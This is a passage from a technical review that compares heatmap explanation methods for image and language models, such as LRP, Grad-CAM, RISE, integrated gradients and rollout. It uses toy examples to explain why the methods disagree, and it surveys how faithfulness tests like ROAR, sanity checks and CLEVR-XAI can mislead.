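Different versions of a method can also share a name. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only in the attention blocks, not the feed-forward blocks. A low score for "LRP" may therefore be the score of an incomplete implementation.

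You and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that AttnLRP can assign different relevance to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4, and its output has a relevance of 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the bracketed product and the 4, then divides the product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. The relevances of 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. The researchers found the same effect in small attention networks without a softmax, which they trained on handwritten digits. These networks can multiply queries, keys and values in either order, and the two orders gave different heatmaps.

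You et al. then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in output. On BERT with film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although it did worse in deletion and insertion tests. CP-LRP's approach of treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in early ones. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes its weaker agreement. When attention is spread evenly because all the scores are large and similar, a small change to one score has little effect, but removing a token may have a large effect.

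Leave-one-out is itself a biased standard, however. It is occlusion applied to tokens, so it too misses evidence that appears twice, like the two cats. It also overcounts factors that are multiplied together, giving each factor in 2 × 3 × 4 the full 24. A method that agrees with leave-one-out more closely also reproduces these errors.

For language models, AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP in the removal tests on LLaMA 2 but worse in the leave-one-out comparison on BERT. For models that combine images and text, GenAtt has the most direct evidence here, from its tests on LXMERT, but those tests don't include AttnLRP or LibraGrad. Mehri and colleagues showed that LibraGrad's heatmaps for a CLIP model follow the text prompt, for example by moving to the cutlery for "spoons and forks", but they judged these heatmaps by eye.

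LRP has become easier to implement. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of basic operations that software already builds to compute gradients, so it doesn't need separate code for each architecture. However, the documentation for LXT, the AttnLRP software library, describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

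## Why the methods disagree about the same prediction

Heatmap methods can disagree even about a network so simple that nobody doubts how it works. Suppose a photograph of a dog has three patches: head, body and sky. Let $h$, $b$ and $s$ be the visible share of each patch, from 0 to 1, and let the score for "dog" be

$$f(h, b, s) = h + b - hb$$

The score is 1 if the head or the body is fully visible, and 0 if both are hidden. The sky has no effect.

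The gradients are $\partial f/\partial h = 1 - b$, $\partial f/\partial b = 1 - h$ and $\partial f/\partial s = 0$. In the full photograph, where $h = b = s = 1$, all three are zero, so the saliency map is blank. Hiding the head completely leaves the output unchanged at $f(0,1,1) = 1$, and hiding only the body leaves it at $f(1,0,1) = 1$. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, therefore also gives zero everywhere.

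In the deletion game, each hidden patch adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Hiding only the head leaves the score at 1, while hiding both head and body brings the score to 0 and adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ below 0.5, the best mask hides both. Gradient descent can't find this mask from the full photograph, because the score has zero gradient there and the penalty favors keeping every patch visible. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by starting from a disc-shaped mask that already suppresses the class.

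In the preservation game, one visible patch is enough for the full score, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 the best mask keeps either the head or the body. The objective favours neither, so the starting mask or a rounding error determines which one the mask keeps.

Integrated gradients start from an empty image and let all the patches fade in together, so $h = b = \alpha$. The head's value is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

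The body's value is the same and the sky's is 0. Together they add up to the score of 1.

With a keep probability of 0.5, RISE assigns 1 to the head and the body and 0.75 to the sky, the same values it gave the two cats and the grass. The sky's value is the average score over all masks. For keep probability $p$, this average is $1 - (1-p)^2$, which is 0.19 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.9$, the head's value is only 0.01 higher than the sky's, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide.

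| Method | Head | Body | Sky | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would the score change if this patch faded slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would the score fall if only this patch were hidden? |
| Deletion game | hidden | hidden | visible | What is the least one can hide to remove the evidence? |
| Preservation game | one of the two visible | | hidden | What is the least one can show to keep the score? |
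| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How much does each patch add as all of them fade in together? |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | What does a randomly masked image score, on average, if this patch is visible? |

Every row is correct. Much of the difference comes from the term $-hb$, which depends on both the head and the body. Each patch alone would add 1 to the score. Occlusion assigns the whole −1 to whichever patch it hides, leaving 0, while integrated gradients assign half to each, leaving 0.5. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in how they mask features or treat such joint terms. Explanations of different aspects of the model's behaviour don't count, because there is no reason to expect them to match.

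The differences can show how the network combines its inputs. If the network needs both head and body, so that $f = hb$, integrated gradients again give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the gradient is now 1, 1 and 0. Both rows are needed to tell whether the head and the body can replace each other.

Attention rollout has no row in the table because $f$ alone doesn't determine its heatmap. Two transformers could both compute $f$ with different attention maps, and rollout would then give different heatmaps. Unlike rollout, the methods of Chefer and colleagues use the gradient of the score, so their heatmaps can fade when the score saturates.

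### More than one sufficient region in real networks

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for the same redundancy in VGG. They divided each ImageNet validation photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the class probability when the rest of the image was black or heavily blurred. In a photograph of a goldfinch, they found three different regions that were each enough for VGG to classify the image confidently as a goldfinch. About 80% of the photographs had a set of 10 or fewer patches that met the 90% threshold.

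It is less clear how often a photograph has several separate regions, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. With the widest search and no shared patches, one table gives an average of 1.87 regions per photograph, but another lists two or more regions for only 18% of photographs, which implies an average of about 1.2. Even if the lower figure is right, about 18% of photographs have the structure of the toy example, and for those the preservation game can return a heatmap that omits an equally good region.

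### "Why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?"

A heatmap also depends on what the class is compared with. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and the granularity is either a single class ("Why husky?") or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). The two can combine, as in "Why a sports car and not other cars?"

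Suppose that in a linear network the head adds 4 to the husky score and the fur adds 3, while for shih-tzu they add 4 and 1. The answers are then:

| Question | Head | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 4 | 3 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | 0 | 2 |
| Why dog? (average of the two breeds) | 4 | 2 |

Like Finer-CAM, the contrastive heatmap leaves out evidence that both classes share. Someone who mistook the pointwise heatmap for the contrastive one would wrongly think that the network tells huskies from shih-tzus by their heads.

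Some methods answer a partly contrastive question without announcing it. The gradient of a softmax probability is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k \Big)$$

The gradient of a class probability is $p_c(\nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k)$, where $s_c$ is the class score before softmax and the sum is the average gradient of all class scores, weighted by their probabilities. With only two classes, this becomes $p_c(1 - p_c)(\nabla s_c - \nabla s_{\text{other}})$, which is a contrastive explanation up to a scale factor. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks and RISE use class probabilities, while Grad-CAM and the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues use the class score. Two of these methods can therefore disagree about a husky because one explains a probability that also depends on the shih-tzu score.

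Even a class-specific method may give nearly the same heatmap for two classes. *CASE* (2025) compared the highest-scoring 5% of pixels for each of a network's two most likely classes and tested whether the two sets typically overlapped by less than half. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM often failed this test, especially on ResNet and VGG. *CASE*, which proposes a rival method, treats the overlap as a defect. That would be fair if a user had asked why the network favored one class over the other. But pointwise heatmaps explain each class separately, so they would be correct to match if the classes were similar breeds and the animal's head was the best evidence for both.

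Elisha and colleagues tested contrastive heatmaps by blacking out the hottest pixels and tracking the gap between two classes' probabilities. On ViT-Base with ImageNet photographs, rollout scored 14.66 and a transformer version of Grad-CAM scored 12.49 (higher is better). Rollout ignores the class, so a heatmap can evidently do well on this test without showing why the model favoured one class over the other.

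### The methods side by side

The table uses the settings from the original papers.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per heatmap | Class-specific | Resolution | Fill | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Last feature maps, classifier weights | 1 forward | Yes | Last grid: 7 × 7 for ResNet50 | None | Convolutional, ending in global average pooling and a linear layer |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps, gradients | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes | Grid of the chosen layer: 14 × 14 for VGG-16 | None | Convolutional; transformers with adaptation |
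| Learned masks (2017) | Gradients | 300 forward and backward | Yes | 28 × 28, enlarged | Blur | Any differentiable classifier |
| Extremal perturbations (2019) | Gradients | 1,600 forward and backward per area | Yes | Limited by the smoothing kernel | Blur | Any differentiable classifier |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | 4,000 forward (VGG-16) or 8,000 (ResNet50) | Yes | 7 × 7 grid, randomly shifted | Black | Any |
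| Rollout | Attention maps | 1 forward | No | One value per patch: 14 × 14 for ViT-Base | None | Transformers with [CLS] and global attention |
| Chefer et al. | Attention maps, gradients; also relevance in the 2020 version | 1 forward, 1 backward; the 2020 version also propagates relevance | Yes | One value per patch | None | Transformers; from 2021 also models with co-attention or a decoder |

With all six areas, extremal perturbations need 9,600 forward and backward passes, although software can process the areas in parallel.

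Differences in resolution alone explain some disagreements. Each cell of CAM's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, while each cell of the 2017 mask covers 8 by 8. The mask can therefore separate a dog's eye from its ear when a CAM heatmap puts both in one cell.

The requirement in the last column excludes many recent vision transformers, because they have no [CLS] token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer models, some of them hybrids with convolutions. Rollout worked on only one of the seven, ViT-B/16, because the others lack the global attention map it needs.

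### How large the disagreements are

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. That figure can overstate the practical problem because rank correlation counts every feature equally. Two heatmaps may both highlight a dog but correlate poorly because they rank hundreds of irrelevant background pixels differently. Krishna and colleagues also check separately whether two explanations pick the same top features and whether they give those features the same sign.

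In Nishankar and colleagues' test of ViT-B/16 on 1,000 photographs, the hottest pixel lay inside the box around the object in 93% of cases for Grad-CAM, 73% for RISE and 64% for rollout. Grad-CAM and rollout therefore disagreed in at least 29% of the photographs, where Grad-CAM's hottest pixel was inside the box and rollout's was outside. For Grad-CAM and RISE, the figure is at least 20%. The true disagreement is probably larger, because two pixels can be far apart within the same box. These figures don't show which heatmap correctly explained the network's prediction.

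Closely related methods can agree well. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), which explains models trained on brain scans, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of at least 0.96, but in one configuration the correlation between integrated gradients and the raw gradient was −0.35. The paper attributes the contrast to what each method computes, since the first two scale the gradient by the input and the raw gradient isn't scaled. The high correlation also suggests that saturation, which makes integrated gradients differ from gradient times input, was mild in these models. Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, as the paper warns, because similar formulas can share the same fault.

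A single method can also produce contradictory heatmaps of the same image when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, found this when explaining a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. They hid one region at a time, either a square of varying size or a superpixel, and replaced it with one of five fills, including the darkest value in the image, the average of a class, pixels shuffled within the region and a patch from elsewhere. Calm water looks dark in radar images, so filling a region with the darkest value may add something that looks like a flood. The heatmap would then show the effect of adding water rather than the effect of removing evidence. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, based on RISE, in which the choice of regions and sampling could matter more than the formula that turns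 the scores into a heatmap.

Comparing heatmaps across networks adds another source of disagreement. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for convolutional networks beside a rollout heatmap for a small vision transformer, all on images of defective wafers. The paper cautions that the two methods compute different objects, so their heatmaps can't be compared directly. The networks also differ, so even the same method could correctly highlight different parts of a wafer for each network. Grad-CAM gave a blank heatmap for the transformer, which the paper describes as expected for that architecture. But Grad-CAM can produce visible heatmaps from a transformer's earlier layers, so the blank may only reflect the choice of layer.

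### Telling an error from a different question

Some disagreements are simply errors. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images, got blank heatmaps from Chefer and colleagues' method on all 100 images tested. The software computed the attention maps it returned on a path parallel to the one leading to the output, so the output had no gradient with respect to them in any of the 24 layers. Because the method needs those gradients, its blank heatmaps provide no information about the detector.

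RISE returned a heatmap for every image in the same test, but only four heatmaps had any positive values. According to the paper, this was because the detector's output was negative however the image was masked. In the three-patch example, subtracting 2 from the score changes the RISE values to −1 for the head, −1 for the body and −1.25 for the sky. The head and body still rank above the sky, but software that discards negative values will show nothing. The calculation is correct here, but it is a mistake to treat zero as the dividing line between evidence for and against the class.

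Other processing can also create differences. Nishankar and colleagues, for instance, took the absolute value of every score before comparing heatmaps, which hides whether each score was evidence for or against a class.

To tell whether methods disagree because of an error or because they measure different things, one can first use the same network, class, output (score or probability) and fill for removed pixels, then rerun each method with a new random seed. If a method's heatmap changes substantially between runs, its disagreement with another method may be due to sampling noise or an unstable search. If the disagreement persists, testing the code on a small function with a known answer, such as $h + b - hb$, can show whether it computes what it should.

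A heatmap can be blank because of saturation or because the software returned no gradients. Dimming the input can show which is the cause. In the three-patch example, dimming the photograph to half strength raises the gradients for the head and the body from 0 to 0.5, so a map that was blank because of saturation becomes visible. If the software returned no gradients, the map stays blank at any brightness.

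## How heatmaps are tested and what the tests miss

Even a correctly computed heatmap can be a poor guide to what the network used. This is hard to check because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what mattered to the network would not need the heatmap. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, such as overlap with a labelled object, the effect of removing pixels, or the change in the heatmap when the network's weights change. A heatmap can score well on any of these for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

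### Agreement with labelled objects

Localisation, segmentation and pointing tests compare the heatmap with a region that a person has drawn. They do not use the network after the heatmap has been made. An object detector that outlined every animal in a photograph would therefore score very highly as an explanation of a classifier, even with no access to that classifier.

These tests only make sense if the classifier relies on the object. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) cite evidence that classifiers often rely on other things. Some failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and some reported a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, a heatmap that correctly highlights the grass will score poorly. A researcher who chose a method by this score would pick one that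 hides the classifier's fault.

Intersection over union also favours heatmaps that fill the object's whole outline. Suppose an animal covers 1,000 pixels and the network uses only its head, which covers 200. A heatmap that marks only the head scores 0.2, below the usual threshold of 0.5, while one that marks the entire animal scores 1. The pointing game avoids this problem because it needs only one pixel on the object. But photographers tend to put objects in the middle, which is why always choosing the centre of the image did so well on VOC.

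### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests do run the network, so they can detect reliance on the background. However, the two scores can contradict each other. In the three-patch photograph from the previous section, the dog's head or its body is enough for a score of 1, and the sky has no effect. Suppose a heatmap wrongly ranks the sky above the body:

| Order of importance | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
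|---|---|---|
| Head, body, sky | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Head, sky, body | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the insertion test, the score reaches 1 as soon as the head is restored, so both orders get the best possible result. In the deletion test, the second order keeps the score at 1 until the body is removed, which is the worst possible result. Someone who reported only insertion would miss the error.

A more serious problem is that the network was not trained on half-erased photographs. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, those networks classified 63.53% of such photographs correctly. Most of the information was still there, so the original network failed largely because the images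 were unlike its training data. A heatmap can therefore get a good deletion score if its hottest pixels are scattered so that deleting them quickly makes the photograph unlike the training images.

Masking methods such as RISE have a further advantage because they also compute their heatmaps from partly erased photographs, often with the same black fill as the test. If the network responds oddly to black shapes, that response affects both the heatmap and its score. The heatmap can then score well without reflecting how the network handles ordinary photographs.

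### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test image and replaced the hottest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset and averaged their accuracy. If a heatmap method finds the important pixels, the retrained networks should do badly. For comparison, they repeated the test with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the network.

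On ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy heatmap before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy heatmaps. Squaring the basic methods' heatmaps without averaging brought them only slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the large gain, but they noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

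This difference may account for part of the result. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so a retrained network can often make up for scattered gaps, but not for the loss of a whole region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so it shouldn't make a heatmap more faithful.

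Even the shape of the removed region can help the new network. If a heatmap outlines a bird precisely, removing that region leaves a bird-shaped grey patch in each training image, and the new network can learn to recognise the patch.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to one particular model. For the classifier that recognises cows by the grass, a faithful heatmap marks the grass. But new networks trained without the grass can learn to recognise the cows themselves. If they do, accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores poorly.

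Hooker and colleagues' demonstration with artificial data also shows the difference. They gave a linear model 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. But their formula adds the same strong noise to all 16 features in varying amounts, so a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it. The original model therefore relied on those features and lost accuracy when they were removed, while retraining produced a model that could manage without them. The deletion test correctly measured the original model's reliance on the features, and ROAR correctly measured which features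 contained information about the label.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't be showing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test for this by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps from before and after. They either randomise one layer after another, starting at the output, until none of the training is left, or randomise a single layer and keep the rest. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the heatmap. In a companion test, they retrain the network on randomly shuffled labels.

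Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for the "tiger cat", combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, so much of the fine detail in that heatmap may have come from edges in the photograph, regardless of what the network had learned about cats.

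Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence for a method, though. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass, because new weights would produce different noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to the weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps dropped to about zero after only the last layer was randomized. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so the heatmaps may change partly because they contain more noise.

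Whether a heatmap "barely changed" can also depend on which correlation the researcher chose. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a transformer designed to be interpretable, and the heatmaps were more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the values, than by rank correlation, which compares only their order.

A failure isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce heatmaps that highlight it because nothing else is there. The paper therefore used images with two objects and trained separate networks to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test, as did the plain gradient. Its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed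 visibly from those of a random network.

Attention rollout uses only the attention maps, so randomising the final classifier can't change its heatmap, even though the network's predictions become worthless. The result of this part of the randomisation test is therefore known in advance. It confirms that rollout doesn't explain how the classifier uses the [CLS] token, but it doesn't show whether rollout correctly traces how information reached that token.

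### Scenes with a known answer

Arras and colleagues test heatmaps without altering the images or the network, using a task in which they know where the relevant information is. Their test set, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network has to answer questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, a single object contains the answer. Another 100,000 involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations, so several objects can be relevant.

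The explained network combines a small convolutional network with layers that compare pairs of image positions in the light of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The main measure is the share of the total heat that falls on the relevant object, which Arras and colleagues call mass accuracy. Unlike intersection over union, it doesn't penalise a heatmap for covering only part of the object. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

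| Method | Heat on the target object | The same, targets over 1,000 pixels | Heat on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

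Guided backpropagation does well here despite failing the weight test. About four fifths of the heat it put on objects fell on the right one (0.58 out of 0.72), whereas an edge detector would have highlighted all of them. Its heatmaps therefore depended on the question.

The test exposes a real weakness in Grad-CAM, but its last place here doesn't show that it would come last on an ordinary photograph classifier. Arras and colleagues attribute the result to the step that averages each feature map's gradient over all positions. That step is harmless in a network such as ResNet50, but the later layers of the tested network treat positions differently, so averaging can cancel out the information about which object mattered. Grad-CAM also does worse on small objects. A second measure takes as many of the hottest pixels as the target has and calculates the fraction that lie on it. Grad-CAM scored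 0.17 overall but 0.55 for large targets, the same as the plain gradient.

Arras and colleagues also tuned every method on the known answers, which a user can't do. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise and sample settings its developers recommend. LRP's first place also deserves some caution because Samek was among the researchers who introduced LRP in 2015. But the tuning applied to all methods, and LRP also led on the harder questions, scoring 0.82 when only the objects the question singles out counted as correct.

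The "known answer" is the region containing the necessary information, but the network may have used information elsewhere. For instance, it might infer an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the labelled region. Arras and colleagues checked for this by looking only at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The results were much the same. Their comparison doesn't include RISE, learned masks or any method for transformers.

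### What complete attributions can't reveal

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both have the completeness property, which means their values add up to the change in output from the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this property doesn't help predict what happens when a feature changes slightly, which is a common use of these values.

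One feature is enough to show the problem. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two networks:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x)$$

Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for each. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first network and lowers that of the second. Nobody can use the attribution to tell which network they have.

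The theorem uses a second property, linearity, to extend this to many features. If a network adds up separate functions of its features, a linear method gives each feature the value it would get from its own function alone. One can then place a function like $f_B$ inside a larger network without affecting the other features' values. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any behaviour near the image, some network has both.

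They need two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image usually does. The second is that the set of possible networks includes functions that behave as required near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and these methods give correct answers for linear models.

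Now suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance when the second is true. For every complete and linear method and every way of reading its values,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

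Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The guarantee has to hold for the worst network in the set, and training may rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with two further results. For a family of very simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differed from that of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on three image datasets and used the attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On tabular data with few features, the three methods outside the theorem sometimes did much better. One pixel usually matters little to an image classifier, and people read heatmaps by region, so these experiments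 provide little evidence about whether a heatmap picks out the right region.

The theorem concerns small changes near the image, so it also leaves the effect of larger changes open. Completeness gives the effect of removing everything. In the one-feature example, an attribution of 1 is exactly the effect of moving the feature to the baseline. Removing one region falls between these two cases, and the attributions can mislead about its effect when regions interact. For example, integrated gradients gave the dog's head 0.5, although hiding the head alone changed nothing.

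The theorem doesn't apply to most methods in this comparison because they aren't complete. The values from Grad-CAM, RISE, rollout and the methods of Chefer and colleagues needn't add up to the class score, and learned masks don't divide the score at all.

LRP is a borderline case. It is designed to conserve the score, but the theorem covers methods that depend only on the function a network computes, and LRP's values can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

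Bilodeau and colleagues write that it remains unproven when Fong and Vedaldi's masks or RISE can be trusted. The plain gradient has a guarantee, but only for sufficiently small changes. They generally advise stating the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect on the output more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. That is more runs than RISE needs for a heatmap, but the result comes with an error rate.

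### An audit across architectures

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares rollout, Grad-CAM and RISE on networks that sort maps of silicon wafers by type of defect. The maps are 64 by 64 pixels and show which chips failed. Four networks took part: ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer; Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a grid of features like a convolutional network; and two convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny was paired with rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM, and RISE served as a common control. These are the deletion scores from one training run per network, where lower is better:

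| Network and method | Black fill | Blur fill | RISE instead, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

With black fill, rollout was clearly ahead of Grad-CAM. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.50 for the ResNet and 0.51 for DenseNet121, so these networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps were about as useful as no heatmap. The highlighted blobs stayed in nearly the same corner whatever the defect. Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.49, also no better than random, so rollout's advantage didn't come from the transformer alone. Attention from only the last layer scored 0.37.

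According to the audit, a method does best when it reads the structures that carry information to the classifier, which are the attention maps in a ViT and the spatial grid in the other networks. But with blur fill instead of black, rollout fell from first place to third and the ResNet's Grad-CAM came first. Black means "no chip here" on a wafer map, so black fill removes a defect cleanly, while blur may leave enough of a compact defect for the network to recognise. RISE did best for all four networks with black fill, which it also uses to make its heatmaps.

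On a second dataset, MVTec AD, the networks had to tell photographs of good products from defective ones. The order changed again:

| Network and method | Deletion | Deletion with RISE instead | Intersection over union with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
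| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

RISE now scored worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings but the best overlap with the labelled defects, so a researcher who looked only at overlap would have preferred it.

The audit suggests that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet may explain the reversal. Filling removed pixels with black could also be responsible, because a black patch on a product may look like a defect. The probability of "defective" would then stay high however many pixels were removed. That would fit DenseNet121's RISE scores, which were about 0.94 for both deletion and insertion, but the audit didn't test this explanation. When it tried finer RISE masks on ViT-Tiny, with a grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of 8 by 8, the deletion score rose from 0.656 to 0.989, although the second figure comes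 from only 50 images instead of 200.

### Which rankings hold up

Rankings can be quite stable within one test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad came out ahead on all three of Hooker and colleagues' datasets. LRP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM kept their order on simple and complex questions in CLEVR-XAI. In the wafer audit with black fill, the order of the four pairings was the same in each of three training runs. Across tests, the order breaks down:

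| Method | ROAR | Weight randomisation | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Worse than random | Passes | Middling |
| Integrated gradients | Worse than random | Sensitive to weights | Near the top |
| Guided backpropagation | Worse than random | Fails; passes a modified version | Fairly good |
| Grad-CAM | Near the top on CIFAR-10 | Passes | Last |

The entry for Grad-CAM under ROAR is based on the smoothing experiment above and on *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which also found that Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10 while integrated gradients did poorly.

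Arras and colleagues say that their results contradict the earlier studies, and they suspect that those studies strayed too far from the original network and images. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline may be a simpler explanation. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline, and the method also did badly with one in CLEVR-XAI. Two tests that seem to disagree about a method may therefore have tested different versions of it.

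The results for vision transformers conflict, and no single test setting obviously explains why. Rollout beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin on ViT-Tiny in the black-fill deletion test on wafers, but Grad-CAM hit the object far more often than rollout on ViT-B/16 in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing test. The network, the images and the measure all differed, so neither result refutes the other. Anyone choosing a method for a particular classifier can't rely on a published ranking and needs to test the candidates on that classifier, using at least two fills and a random deletion order for comparison.

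## Explanations that list attributes

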